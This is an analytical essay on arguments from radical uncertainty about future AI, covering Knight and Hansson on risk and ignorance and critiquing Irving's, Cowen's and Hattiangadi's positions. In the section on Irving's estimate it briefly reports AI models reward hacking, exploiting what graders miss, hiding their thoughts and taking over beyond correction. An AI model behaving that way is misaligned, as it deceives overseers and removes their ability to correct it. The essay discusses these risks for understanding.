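# Arguments from radical uncertainty about future AI capabilities and the standards for judging them

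## Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Under radical uncertainty, nobody knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and the list of outcomes may itself be incomplete. Arguments from radical uncertainty about artificial intelligence (AI) start from the premise that nobody can know what future AI systems will be able to do. People on every side of the AI debate argue this way, variously concluding that companies should slow down or stop building more powerful systems, that they should carry on, or that the public can safely ignore the alleged dangers. Economists were writing about unmeasurable uncertainty in the 1920s, and philosophers of risk have since discussed unknown dangers from nuclear reactors, new chemicals and genetically altered organisms. Whether such an argument works depends on exactly what is unknown and on what people may still reasonably believe or do without knowing it.

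One decision can illustrate the different kinds of ignorance. An AI company has trained a model and must decide whether to train another with ten times the computing power. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by an international team of experts, puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

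### Knight's distinction

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A gambler can calculate the chance of a six from the shape of the die. An insurer cannot calculate the chance of a house fire that way, but can estimate it from past fires. A champagne maker knows that a fairly constant share of bottles will burst, and treats the loss as a cost of production. All three face risk in Knight's sense, because their losses even out over many cases.

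Knight's example of true uncertainty was a manufacturer considering a large investment in a bigger factory. The manufacturer can do some of the calculations, but the case is "so entirely unique" that there are too few similar cases to tabulate. The laboratory is in much the same position, though part of its problem is ordinary risk. If its records show that 3% of its chips fail each month, it can budget for replacements as the champagne maker budgets for broken glass. No such record exists for what a model of unprecedented size will do.

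The line between risk and uncertainty is not sharp. Knight allowed for every gradation between a uniform group of insured houses and a unique judgment, and he observed that business people state their guesses as odds anyway.

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has since defined risk and uncertainty more formally. The philosopher Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, took the definitions from a 1957 textbook by Luce and Raiffa. A person decides under risk when each option leads to one of several specified outcomes and the probability of each is known. A person decides under uncertainty when the outcomes are specified but their probabilities are unknown or do not make sense. Roulette is the standard case of risk. Hansson's example of uncertainty is an explorer entering an unexplored jungle, who knows that there are tigers and snakes but can only guess at the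 chance of an attack.

Hansson thought that risk analysts too often treat the jungle, where probabilities are unknown, as a casino, where they are known. He called this habit the "tuxedo syndrome". In an earlier essay, *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he went further and argued that nearly all real decisions are decisions under uncertainty, and that treating one as a decision under risk simplifies it. The simplification can be useful, since nobody can keep every doubt in mind. A laboratory that writes "5% chance of serious misuse" in a planning document has simplified in this way, and the figure can hide how little evidence supports it.

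### Credence, reference class and expected value

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. If the laboratory's director has a credence of 0.2 that the new model will be able to break into a well-defended computer network, she thinks it four times as likely that it will not. The number describes her state of mind, and another informed person may have a different one. Bengio and colleagues reported a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among skilled general forecasters. (Philosophers dispute whether a credence must be a single number or may be a range.)

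People often base a credence on a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. Suppose the laboratory has enlarged its models eight times, and two of the new models had a dangerous skill that nobody had foreseen. Using all eight cases, the estimated chance of this happening again is 25%. But suppose only two of the eight were tenfold enlargements, and one of those produced a model with such a skill. If the reference class includes only tenfold enlargements, the estimate is 50%, from a sample of two.

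The two calculations use the same facts and differ only in what counts as a "similar" case. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* already describes this difficulty. Anyone can form a class by defining similarity loosely enough, but Knight found it hard to imagine a manufacturer relying on the success rate of factory extensions in general. Hansson used the example of the airbag, where accident statistics from older cars are a fair guide to a new model if the construction is essentially the same, but a poor one if the engineers have changed it significantly. The laboratory has to judge how significant a change a tenfold enlargement is.

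The expected value of a decision is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the training run costs $2 billion and has a 70% chance of bringing in $4 billion and a 30% chance of bringing in nothing, its expected value is 0.7 × 4 − 2, a gain of $0.8 billion. This is the average gain over many such bets. The laboratory is making only one, so it will end up either $2 billion ahead or $2 billion behind.

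Even when the numbers are sound, expected value can leave out morally relevant differences between risks. A 1-in-1,000 chance that 1,000 people die and a 1-in-10 chance that ten people die both have an expected value of one death, but Hansson pointed out that there can be moral reasons to regard one as worse than the other. Calculating expected value also requires a probability for every possible outcome. Someone who knows only the possible outcomes must use another decision rule, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

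### Great uncertainty

So far the laboratory has known its options and their possible consequences. Hansson's *Decision making under great uncertainty* (1996) deals with decisions made without even this knowledge. It distinguishes four components of such uncertainty: the options are not well determined, the consequences of at least one option are unknown, it is unclear whether experts and other informants are reliable, and the decision maker's values are not precise enough to settle the decision.

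The laboratory faces all of them. It has more options than training the model or not, because it could also train in stages with tests between them, train the model and keep it in-house, or wait a year. It cannot predict the consequences of every option. Its safety team may put the chance of a serious accident at 2%, but the board has to consider how often such teams are wrong. Hansson argued in 2004 that, for people outside a field, the chance that the experts are mistaken may be the larger part of the danger. The directors may also never have decided how much profit they would give up to spare strangers a small chance of harm.

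Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, gave "deep uncertainty" as another name for this condition and added questions of timing, such as whether to collect more information before choosing. The same paper distinguishes what a person does not know from what a person has not decided. A student may not know what grade is coming because the teacher has not yet marked the work and decided on one. The public may not know whether a laboratory will release its new model, but for the laboratory this is largely a decision it has yet to make. When a company says that nobody can know how its technology will be used, part of that ignorance may come from decisions the company itself has not made.

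A laboratory may sincerely plan to halt a training run if tests reveal a dangerous skill, but then carry on when the time comes, with $2 billion spent and a rival close behind. Hansson gives the everyday example of a person who intends to go to the gym twice a week and is deciding whether to buy an annual card. The example raises the question of whether she should treat her future visits as something she controls or predict them as she would a stranger's.

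### Outcomes missing from the list

A person may also fail to consider a relevant outcome. Steele and Stefánsson call this limited awareness in *Beyond Uncertainty*, and many writers call it unawareness. Sometimes the person lacks the concepts, as early industrialists did when they built coal-fired factories with no idea that the smoke might warm the planet. Sometimes the person knows of the possibility but doesn't think of it. Steele and Stefánsson's main example falls between these cases. A conservationist is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus. She considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus, and overlooks the possibility that it might eat native plants and become a pest itself.

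Unawareness causes a special difficulty for probability because the probabilities of a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes must add up to one. Suppose an AI laboratory gives its model a 0.5 probability of being a commercial success, 0.3 of being a disappointment and 0.2 of being a success that criminals misuse. These already add up to one, so the laboratory has in effect given every other outcome no chance, including those it has never considered. Nor could it have reserved some probability in advance for an outcome it had not thought of.

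The obvious fix is to add a line for "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all. The laboratory might give it 0.05 and scale the other figures down to 0.475, 0.285 and 0.19, so that the total is still one. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this works if the new line is meant to cover every other way the world could turn out, because understanding it would require some grasp of the full set of possibilities, including those a person cannot describe. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-alls and argues that orthodox probability theory can account well for new ideas, because discovering a possibility amounts to dividing something one already had in view more finely.

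The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest catch-all for people who expect surprises, which stands for whatever those people suspect they have left out. Their example is a policy-maker considering spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. She may prefer spraying under every outcome she can describe and still refuse because she fears outcomes she cannot describe.

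A similar worry applies to the laboratory, whose training run had an expected gain of $0.8 billion. If the laboratory now assigns a 5% probability to "something else", the outcomes it has described contribute 0.95 × $0.8 billion, or $0.76 billion. The project would then have an expected loss if the average loss under "something else" exceeded $15.2 billion, because 5% of $15.2 billion is $0.76 billion. The decision may therefore depend on the 5% and the size of the loss, and the calculation does not help the laboratory choose either number for outcomes that no one there has been able to describe.

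### What is unknown about AI

People who say the future of AI is unknowable may mean that nobody knows what a model will be able to do, when it will be able to do it, or how that will affect society. Evidence about one of these questions may do little to settle the others.

Laboratories have a fairly steady measure of general progress called pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers tune it for use. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's internal measurements and argued that developers should adopt this kind of figure as a common measure. But a laboratory cannot tell from a lower loss which skills the model will have. Bengio and colleagues noted that particular abilities can appear suddenly while overall performance improves smoothly. For instance, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted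 them to work step by step. Because that ability depended on the prompt, a laboratory may not know everything a finished model can do.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will gain a given capability. They presented four scenarios for 2030, developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and called all four plausible. This is close to a textbook case of uncertainty, because the outcomes are listed without probabilities. Later evidence can still make a scenario seem more or less likely. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's data that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This counts against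 a stall, at least at one company. It also shows that the pace can change abruptly, which makes it harder to predict when a particular skill will appear.

Even if the laboratory knew which skills a model would have and when, the effects on society would stay uncertain. Software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. But medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training before they are widely used, according to Bengio and colleagues. The effects of a new ability depend on what regulators, customers and criminals do, which no advance test of the model will measure.

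### Believing and acting

A laboratory that believes a new model will probably be harmless must still decide whether to train it, and that decision also depends on how bad the harm would be, what the laboratory would lose by waiting and what else it could do instead. Hansson illustrated this difference between belief and action in 2004 with a revolver that he has checked carefully and is prepared to say he knows is unloaded. If someone then points it at his head and asks whether they may pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no. His evidence about the gun is the same, but because the stakes are higher, he can reasonably ignore less doubt.

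The same holds for evidence that falls short of scientific proof. Hansson argued that suspicions about a chemical may be too weak to justify describing it as dangerous in a textbook, but strong enough to justify changing how people use it. The laboratory's director can likewise think it unlikely that the new model could break into a bank and still consistently insist on testing it before customers get access, because her caution doesn't require her to believe that a break-in is likely.

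A director's confidence in her estimate also matters. Knight held that action depends as much on a person's confidence in an opinion as on how favourable the opinion is. Two directors might both put the chance of a dangerous skill at 0.2, one after months of experiments with smaller models and the other after a quick guess. The director who guessed has more reason to pay for experiments before committing $2 billion, because cheap tests could easily change her estimate.

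"Nobody can know what the next model will do" is a claim about knowledge. Someone who concludes from it that the laboratory must wait, or that it may go ahead, also needs a premise about how bad a mistake would be in each direction.

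## What people conclude from not knowing

Three people have drawn incompatible conclusions from the premise that nobody can know where AI is heading. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, wants developers to pause. The economist Tyler Cowen wants society to go ahead. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi sees no rational basis for worrying that AI will outsmart people and destroy them. Writing out each argument as numbered steps shows that it needs at least one premise its author left unstated.

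### Irving's argument for a pause

Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and then became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. He now has the same job at Resolution, an organisation that studies how to keep very capable AI acting as people intend. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He said he was not claiming precision, and that he meant the figure to highlight how many basic disputes about AI remain open. His argument runs roughly like this:

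1. Experts have not settled several fundamental disputes about the future and safety of AI, and human survival depends on the answers.
2. They will probably not settle them until it is too late to change course.
3. So the chance of extinction is about 50%.
4. So developers should pause now, without waiting for the disputes to end.

Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2. Engineers could argue for years about whether a dam might burst without any of them putting the chance at 50%. To reach 50% from disagreement alone, Irving would have to assume that when experts cannot settle whether something will happen, it is about as likely to happen as not.

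Step 4 depends on a different unstated premise, that pausing by mistake would do less harm than continuing by mistake. Irving defended something close to this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He argued that if companies stopped training new models, the economy would still gain enormously from the current ones, because businesses have only begun to learn how to use them. He granted that a pause would have a downside, since stronger models would do more things better and probably more cheaply.

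His reason for step 2 is that he expects people to be arguing about when superintelligence will arrive even a week before somebody trains it. If that is right, a government that waits for the experts to agree will wait too long. The government could still learn a good deal in the meantime, since evidence can shift the odds long before everyone accepts it.

### Cowen's argument for going ahead

Cowen published his argument in March 2023 on his blog, Marginal Revolution, and The Free Press reprinted it that spring. Cowen (2023) recommended "radical agnosticism" about what AI will eventually do:

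1. Nobody can predict the medium-term or long-term effects of a radical new technology.
2. AI is a radical new technology.
3. So every specific scenario for its future, extinction included, is unlikely.
4. The stability that most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so keeping things as they are is not an option.
5. AI promises immense benefits, may help with other threats to human survival and may prolong American leadership, while waiting might leave China to shape the technology.
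6. So society should go ahead.

Cowen expected readers to ask whether they would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely. In step 4, he answers that nobody can choose to stay on the ground. He also supports AI safety research and has funded some of it.

To get from step 3 to step 6, Cowen has to assume, without saying so, that extinction deserves no special weight in the decision because it is only one of many unlikely futures. Step 5 is also a problem because it consists largely of forecasts. A person who thinks nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of AI can hardly be sure that it will prolong American power. Cowen does allow that people can predict short-term effects, if imperfectly, so he could defend some of the benefits in step 5 as short-term, but then he would have to accept short-term predictions of harm as well.

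The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander said he had trouble finding a stronger version of Cowen's argument, and he rejected three candidates.

Perhaps Cowen was relying on a base rate, meaning how often something has happened before. Almost nothing has ever come close to killing all of humanity, so on that view only a strong argument could show that AI will, and nobody has strong arguments about something so uncertain. Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. No base rate exists for that, and he thought the same was true of AI. Here again, any rate would depend on the choice of reference class. Someone who counts a hundred major inventions since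 the beginning of farming, none of which killed everyone, gets a rate of about 0%. Someone who counts the dozen or so times that, in Alexander's rough account of human evolution, a species gave rise to a cleverer one that wiped it out gets about 100%.

Cowen may instead have been counting scenarios, reasoning that if AI could turn out in a hundred ways and only one of them is extinction, the chance of extinction is 1%. Alexander pointed out that the starship's crew might want to study humans, convert them, share advanced technology with them, or buy some uranium and leave, and that a person could get the chance of an attack below half a percent by imagining more scenarios. The method works only if the scenarios are equally likely and equally specific. "The aliens want to study us" includes many more possibilities than a story about aliens whose religion requires them to hand out gingerbread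 at fixed intervals.

The remaining possibility was that Cowen gave anything unproved no chance of being true. Alexander compared this to doctors saying, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people. Nobody had yet done the study, so they could conclude very little from the lack of evidence.

These replies deal with steps 1 to 3. The passages Alexander quoted leave out steps 4 and 5, so a reader of his post would not learn that Cowen also argued from the lack of a safe alternative and from the benefits of AI. Cowen concluded that going ahead is the better bet, which is a weaker claim than that everything will be fine.

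Cowen's case against the pessimists has a stronger version than any Alexander gave. The printing press helped bring about the scientific revolution and, according to Cowen, the religious wars of the seventeenth century, and nobody in Gutenberg's day had any real idea that either was coming. Anyone who reasons about the distant effects of AI is attempting something at which people have always failed. Cowen added that such reasoning tends to err toward pessimism, because a story in which everything ends is short and easy to follow, while it is very hard to explain how a transformed society would work. People who argue about AI for long enough will therefore become more pessimistic, whether or not the danger is real. On this reading, Cowen was giving a reason to distrust a way of forming beliefs, so the high estimates that clever people have reached by argument are weaker evidence of danger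 than they seem.

That is a fair reason to doubt someone who reaches 90% through a long chain of speculation. It does not show that extinction is a "distant possibility", because correcting for a bias requires some idea of its size. Cowen's explanation of the bias, that people drift towards pessimism because destroying is easier than creating, also weakens his point. If destroying is easier, stories of destruction come readily to mind partly because there are more ways for things to go badly.

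Cowen's later statement of his position relies less on ignorance. According to the episode description in his *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that the worriers need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain. Those claims concern the burden of proof and the downsides of acting, and a critic can dispute them without settling what AI will do in fifty years.

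### Hattiangadi's argument against concern

Hattiangadi made her argument in a short video from the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, where she is a researcher. Her colleague Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, transcribed the passage and criticised it. She set aside cases in which people use machines to do harm or machines cause harm by accident, and considered only AI that becomes smarter than humans:

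1. The scenarios in which AI destroys humanity require it to become smarter than people.
2. Those who think this likely by 2030 rely on recursive self-improvement, in which machines build machines smarter than themselves.
3. Nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to do this. Anyone who could would have built the smarter machine already.
4. So it is pure speculation that machines will soon build machines smarter than people.
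5. So there is no rational basis for concern.

She gets from step 4 to step 5 by assuming that it is rational to worry about a future technology only if somebody can already describe how to build it.

Häggström replied that this would rule out concern about every technology that does not yet exist. Step 3 applies to any machine that has not been built, because nobody yet knows in detail how to build it. Economists' growth forecasts for the coming decades would have no rational basis, since they depend on inventions that no one has made. Physicists' warnings about atomic weapons in 1939 would not have made sense either. In practice, Hattiangadi's premise would leave society to proceed by trial and error. Häggström agreed that this has mostly served people well, because when an inventor dies in a crash, others can study the wreck and improve the design. But he doubted that anyone would be left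 to learn from a superintelligent machine that went wrong.

Step 3 also supports step 4 less than it seems to, because engineers can build a system without being able to describe how it will do its job. Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example from DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. At one stage, its rating from games against itself looked superhuman, yet a human player beat it easily. The developers tested and corrected the program until it beat the human just as easily, and they didn't have to specify every operation of a champion player in advance.

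Still, when Hattiangadi called it baseless to say that smarter-than-human AI is "likely to happen by 2030", she may have been objecting only to confident dates. If nobody knows what steps remain, we cannot be sure that four years will be enough. Häggström's objection does not apply to this narrower claim. A person can doubt that fusion power stations will be common by 2030 and still think fusion worth planning for. Häggström himself likes Nassim Nicholas Taleb's remark that a Stone Age thinker able to predict the wheel would already know how to make one, and he takes it as a reason to be humble about predictions.

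The narrower argument, though, shows at most that nobody has established that such AI is likely by 2030. Someone could accept that, still put the chance at 10% by 2030 or 50% by 2040, and be concerned about either. A person who does not know how many steps remain also cannot be confident that there are many.

### Why ignorance yields no number

Both Irving's 50% and the 1% that Alexander found in Cowen look like applications of the principle of indifference, under which a person with no reason to think any one possibility more likely than another should give them all the same probability. The principle works well for an ordinary die, because the six faces are physically alike and everyone agrees that there are six, but the future of AI has no such ready-made set of possibilities.

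Suppose a person who knows nothing about AI's future applies the principle of indifference, giving every outcome she lists the same probability. If she lists two outcomes, extinction and no extinction, the probability of extinction is 50%. If she lists five (progress stalls, AI becomes a useful tool, people lose control of AI but survive, war fought with AI wrecks civilisation but leaves survivors, or AI kills everyone), it drops to 20%. If she lists a hundred, with extinction as one of them, it drops to 1%, even though she has learned nothing about AI.

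Someone who assigns equal probability to every outcome she lists can raise the probability of extinction as easily as she can lower it. If she lists nine outcomes in which AI kills everyone and one in which it does not, she gets 90%. In general, she chooses how many outcomes to list (*n*) and how many of them involve extinction (*k*), and the probability she gets is *k*/*n*.

The wording of the question has the same effect. People in the AI industry often give their estimates as "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and that people mean different things by "doom". Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. On the list of five outcomes above, doom gets 20% if it means only extinction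 and 60% if it includes the other two.

Restricting the principle to equally specific outcomes would require some knowledge of how AI might develop, for example to decide whether "people lose control of AI" is as specific as "progress stalls". A person with that knowledge is no longer reasoning from ignorance alone. A more basic problem under radical uncertainty is that the list of outcomes may be incomplete. If she added "something nobody has thought of" to the five outcomes, the probability she assigns to extinction would fall from 20% to about 17%, merely because she had admitted she might have missed something.

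Alexander wrote that anyone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and his example was the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" The rule seems reasonable only while the words mean nothing. Someone might then learn that every bloxor is exactly one of three things, greeblic, mivic or tarnic, but still have no idea which. If she gives each of the three statements 50%, her probabilities add up to 150%, which is impossible for outcomes that exclude one another.

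People are in this position with AI from the start, because they understand the words and can name several mutually exclusive outcomes. Alexander's objection to counting a hundred scenarios therefore applies equally to counting two. "AI kills everyone" is a fairly specific outcome, while "AI does not kill everyone" covers every other possible future.

He did not use the rule for his own estimate. He put the chance of extinction at 33%, a figure he said he had reached by thinking about the question at length. He used the 50% to challenge Cowen, arguing that anyone who gives a different number must be relying on something besides ignorance and should say what it is. That is a good demand, but it also applies to people who say 50%.

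### What supports Irving's estimate

Irving has more to go on than the unsettled disputes. If he had only those, his 50% would come from having divided the future into two possibilities. According to a summary of his essay in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he argued that a superintelligent system would need only four types of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AI systems. He thought these were very close to skills that companies already deliberately train for.

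Irving gives his clearest reasons for thinking that a machine with those skills might use them against people in the interview with 80,000 Hours. Developers can still check most of what today's models do, and all their evidence about good behaviour comes from such models. He expects things to change, perhaps suddenly, once people can no longer follow the work they are supposed to be grading. His example was a Go program that trains only against a weak opponent, learns tricks that beat it, and then loses badly to a strong one. Similarly, a model could learn to exploit whatever its human graders miss.

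He also described an experiment that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI. Pairs of people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the problems. A dishonest debater could win by making a false argument so complicated that neither debater could find the flaw. Developers who hope to supervise advanced AI by having models debate each other could face the same problem.

Companies have tried hard to stop their models from reward hacking (getting high scores in ways the developers did not intend), but the models they release still do it. Irving thinks such failures will matter more as models grow stronger, because developers may not get a second try. He illustrated this by supposing that 20% of attempts fail. In his example, a failed attempt to build a more capable model leaves the company with a poor product and some lost time, but after a failed attempt to make a superintelligent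 model safe, the model takes over and nobody can correct the mistake.

This evidence should lead someone who had put the chance of extinction at one in a million to raise it, but it doesn't lead to 50% in particular. Irving gave no probability of extinction in the interview, and he took seriously the possibility that things go well. A model might start out close enough to good behaviour to help train its successors to behave well too. He also described two bad possibilities. A model might start too far from good behaviour and get steadily worse, or developers might choose a training method that leads to disaster almost wherever the model starts. Giving these three possibilities equal weight puts the chance of a bad result at 67%, while merging the two bad ones and then weighting equally puts it at 50%.

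His figure is best understood as the credence of an experienced researcher who finds the evidence worrying and inconclusive. Another researcher could accept all his observations and say 10%. She might still agree with him about the pause if she agreed that a failure would be permanent and that existing models would keep the economy growing in the meantime.

### Turning the argument around

One way to test how much ignorance contributes to an argument is to keep the premise that nobody knows and replace the conclusion with its opposite. If the argument is no worse, the person making it is relying on some other premise, or on none. Rhetorical uncertainty is an appeal to ignorance that fails this test, because the ignorance does not favour the conclusion over its rivals. The safe uncertainty fallacy is the reassuring kind, but arguing that the situation is completely uncertain and people are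 therefore doomed is the same mistake. Hansson devised related tests for arguments that start from a mere possibility.

The premise that nobody can foresee what AI will do supports going ahead no better than it supports stopping. Cowen's case for going ahead therefore depends on his claims about the benefits of AI and the lack of a safe alternative, which people can examine. He wrote that no form of international cooperation was under consideration. Irving told 80,000 Hours that one could probably list fewer than ten people whose agreement would be enough for a slowdown. The history of the printing press will not settle this disagreement, because it is about politics.

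Irving's premise can also support faster development rather than a pause. Experts may not find out until too late whether AI will kill everyone, but they may also not find out until too late whether AI would have prevented some other catastrophe. It helps Irving's case that a pause is reversible and extinction is not, but a catastrophe that AI might have prevented could be irreversible too. He therefore also needs the claim that advanced AI, built now, is more likely to cause such a disaster than to avert one. His evidence about training and supervision is relevant to that claim, but the mere existence of a dispute is not.

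Hattiangadi concluded that there is no rational basis for concern because nobody can describe how machines would build smarter machines. One could as easily conclude from the same premise that nobody can rationally be confident such machines are far off.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers drew a sounder conclusion from his uncertainty. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explained that he had joined the scientific advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be, and the stakes were so high that he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. This is plainly a better argument than the reverse, that nobody should look into the danger because nobody knows how serious it is. Thinking about the question takes little effort compared with what is at stake, and it may change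 what people decide to do.

Gowers also wrote that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. But mathematicians who study AI might also help companies build dangerous systems sooner. If that raised the probability by 0.1%, the expected loss would be the same. To count the lives as saved, one needs a reason, beyond uncertainty about AI, to think that the work is more likely to make AI safer than to hasten the danger.

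## Mere possibilities and possibilities that deserve weight

Much of the argument about AI starts from the fact that something could happen. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) called this a mere possibility argument, one that draws a conclusion from the possibility that an action may lead to, or be followed by, certain consequences. He was writing about nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules), where critics and enthusiasts were arguing mostly about devices that nobody had built.

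In the negative version of the argument, people should not do A because it can lead to B, and B should not happen. For example, someone might oppose developing nanotechnology because it could lead to a new means of controlling people's minds. In the positive version, people should do A because it can lead to B, and B should happen. Someone might support nanotechnology because it could lead to a tiny device that clears plaque from arteries. People argue the same way about AI when they oppose a new model because it could help a terrorist, or favour it because it could find a cure for dementia, without saying how likely that outcome is.

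Sometimes a mere possibility is enough to settle a decision. Hansson imagined a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, holds it to his head and prepares to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it might be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should put it down, because he gives up only a joke by doing so. Now suppose someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because they might turn out to be toxic after years of use. Hansson found this argument much less persuasive, because the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

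Even Hansson's best example of a mere possibility, the warning that the pistol might be loaded, relies on a good deal of ordinary knowledge about pistols. Nobody would take the same warning seriously if the visitor had picked up a banana. A claim about AI can have the same wording and be much weaker if nobody has comparable knowledge of how the harm would come about.

### An unlimited supply

Anyone can make up as many mere possibilities as they like. Almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war, and so could failing to act. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), Hansson added that any new medical treatment could have lethal side effects and that terrorists could find a use for any new device. Nobody can take all of these possibilities into account and still make decisions.

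People usually consider only the possibilities that somebody has mentioned, which Hansson regarded as a fallacy. Another fallacy is to notice only the possibilities that support what one already believes. Hansson thought the selection of possibilities was most likely to be lopsided when rich or passionate groups campaigned on one side of an issue and nobody campaigned on the other.

### Hansson's five steps

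In 2011 Hansson set out a procedure for sorting these arguments. It doesn't require anyone to predict a technology's effects, which he thought people had repeatedly failed to do. It begins with a search for possibilities that support different conclusions, so someone worried that drug carriers might be toxic also has to consider the patients they might save.

The next step is to check the scientific evidence. Someone who tells a smoker that cigarettes can kill is offering a mere possibility, and the smoker can answer that newspapers say the same about eggs and milk. That answer fails once the speaker adds that smoking kills about half of smokers prematurely. Evidence can also rule out a possibility. In 1969 a letter in Nature warned that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might convert all the water on Earth and end life. Chemists soon showed that polywater did not exist. Hansson pointed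 out that if scientists had heeded the warning, nobody would have tried to repeat the experiments, and we might still not know that it didn't exist.

Evidence often cannot rule out a possibility completely. Science cannot prove that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has never contributed to a case of autism. But researchers have found autism no more common among vaccinated people, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. According to Hansson, this possibility deserves no more weight than the possibility that strawberry ice cream causes autism, or that the vaccine protects against it.

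Two symmetry tests, which make up the third step, deal with possibilities of this kind. In the test of alternative effects, one looks for an opposite effect of the same action:

1. A can lead to B, and B should not happen, so people should not do A.
2. But if people do A, another effect, B′, is no less plausible than B.
3. Bringing about B′ is at least as urgent as preventing B.
4. So people should do A.

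To defeat a positive argument, a critic looks for a harmful B′ that is at least as urgent to prevent as B is to bring about, and concludes that people should not do A. Hansson explained that B′ is "no less plausible" if it is at least as plausible as B or if nobody can tell which is more plausible. He also conceded that line 4 can go too far, because if B and B′ are equally urgent, they only cancel out, and people have no reason yet to do A or to avoid it.

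Hansson's simplest example is a brain implant that could control a person's behaviour. The same technology might let disabled people regain movement and sensation. Another example is insect-sized flying robots, which armies might use to attack. Governments might also use them to gather intelligence, and if reliable intelligence makes war less likely, the robots could help to keep the peace. The critic can answer that terrorists might use them too, and the defender can reply that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson left this argument unresolved, but he thought the test was useful because it made people examine their assumptions.

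In the test of alternative causes, one asks whether the effect is just as plausible without the action:

1. A can lead to B, and B should not happen, so people should not do A.
2. But if people do not do A, B or some similar effect, B′, is no less plausible than B would be if they did.
3. Preventing B′ is at least as urgent as preventing B.
4. So people should do A.

Line 4 needs the same qualification as before. The positive version again swaps good effects for bad and ends with the conclusion that people should not do A. Hansson applied the test to the fear of a "nano divide" between people who have nanotechnology and people who don't. The world already has such divides in sanitation, food and medicine, and any useful new technology could create another, including whatever governments would fund instead of nanotechnology. He also applied the test to the hope that nanotechnology would make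 it cheap to remove salt from seawater. Nobody could say how it would do so, so the breakthrough might just as well come from biotechnology. The hope may be a reason to fund research in general, but not nanotechnology in particular.

For possibilities that pass both tests, the fourth step is to judge how serious they are. Hansson imagined a genetically altered earthworm that aerates soil better than the common one and would eventually replace it. He thought a person could reasonably refuse to release it even if scientists had answered every specific worry, because it might do harm in ways nobody had thought of. A second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might conceivably lead to nuclear war, but so might a decision not to build it. The worm is different because it is new, nothing limits its spread, and it would disturb an ecosystem whose balance people might be unable to restore.

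The last step, hypothetical retrospection, comes from Hansson's *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007). A decision maker imagines looking back at her decision from one of the possible futures. She judges it by the values she has now and the information she had when she made it. After repeating this for other futures, she chooses an option that she would find morally acceptable looking back from any of them. A bad outcome doesn't by itself make a decision wrong. Someone who declines a lottery ticket that later wins may be sorry, but she reasoned correctly. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), which adapts the method for machines, emphasises that she must always compare options rather than assess one in isolation. She therefore cannot reject an option merely because it might end badly, if the alternatives might end worse.

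### Three claims about AI

An obvious counter to the claim that "AI may lead to war" is that AI might help countries monitor one another's forces and avoid a war that would have started by mistake. Scientists cannot evaluate the claim until somebody says which AI systems would cause a war, and how. It also fails both symmetry tests, because given so little information, AI is no less likely to prevent a war than to cause one, and wars also start without AI. As it stands, the claim should carry no weight in a decision about whether to train a model.

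A more specific version of the argument might deserve some weight. Suppose new AI systems could track the submarines that carry a country's nuclear missiles. The country could no longer count on being able to retaliate after an attack, so in a crisis it would have a reason to fire first. This version specifies a capability and how it could lead to war. An opponent would need an equally specific account of how the same capability could keep the peace to match it.

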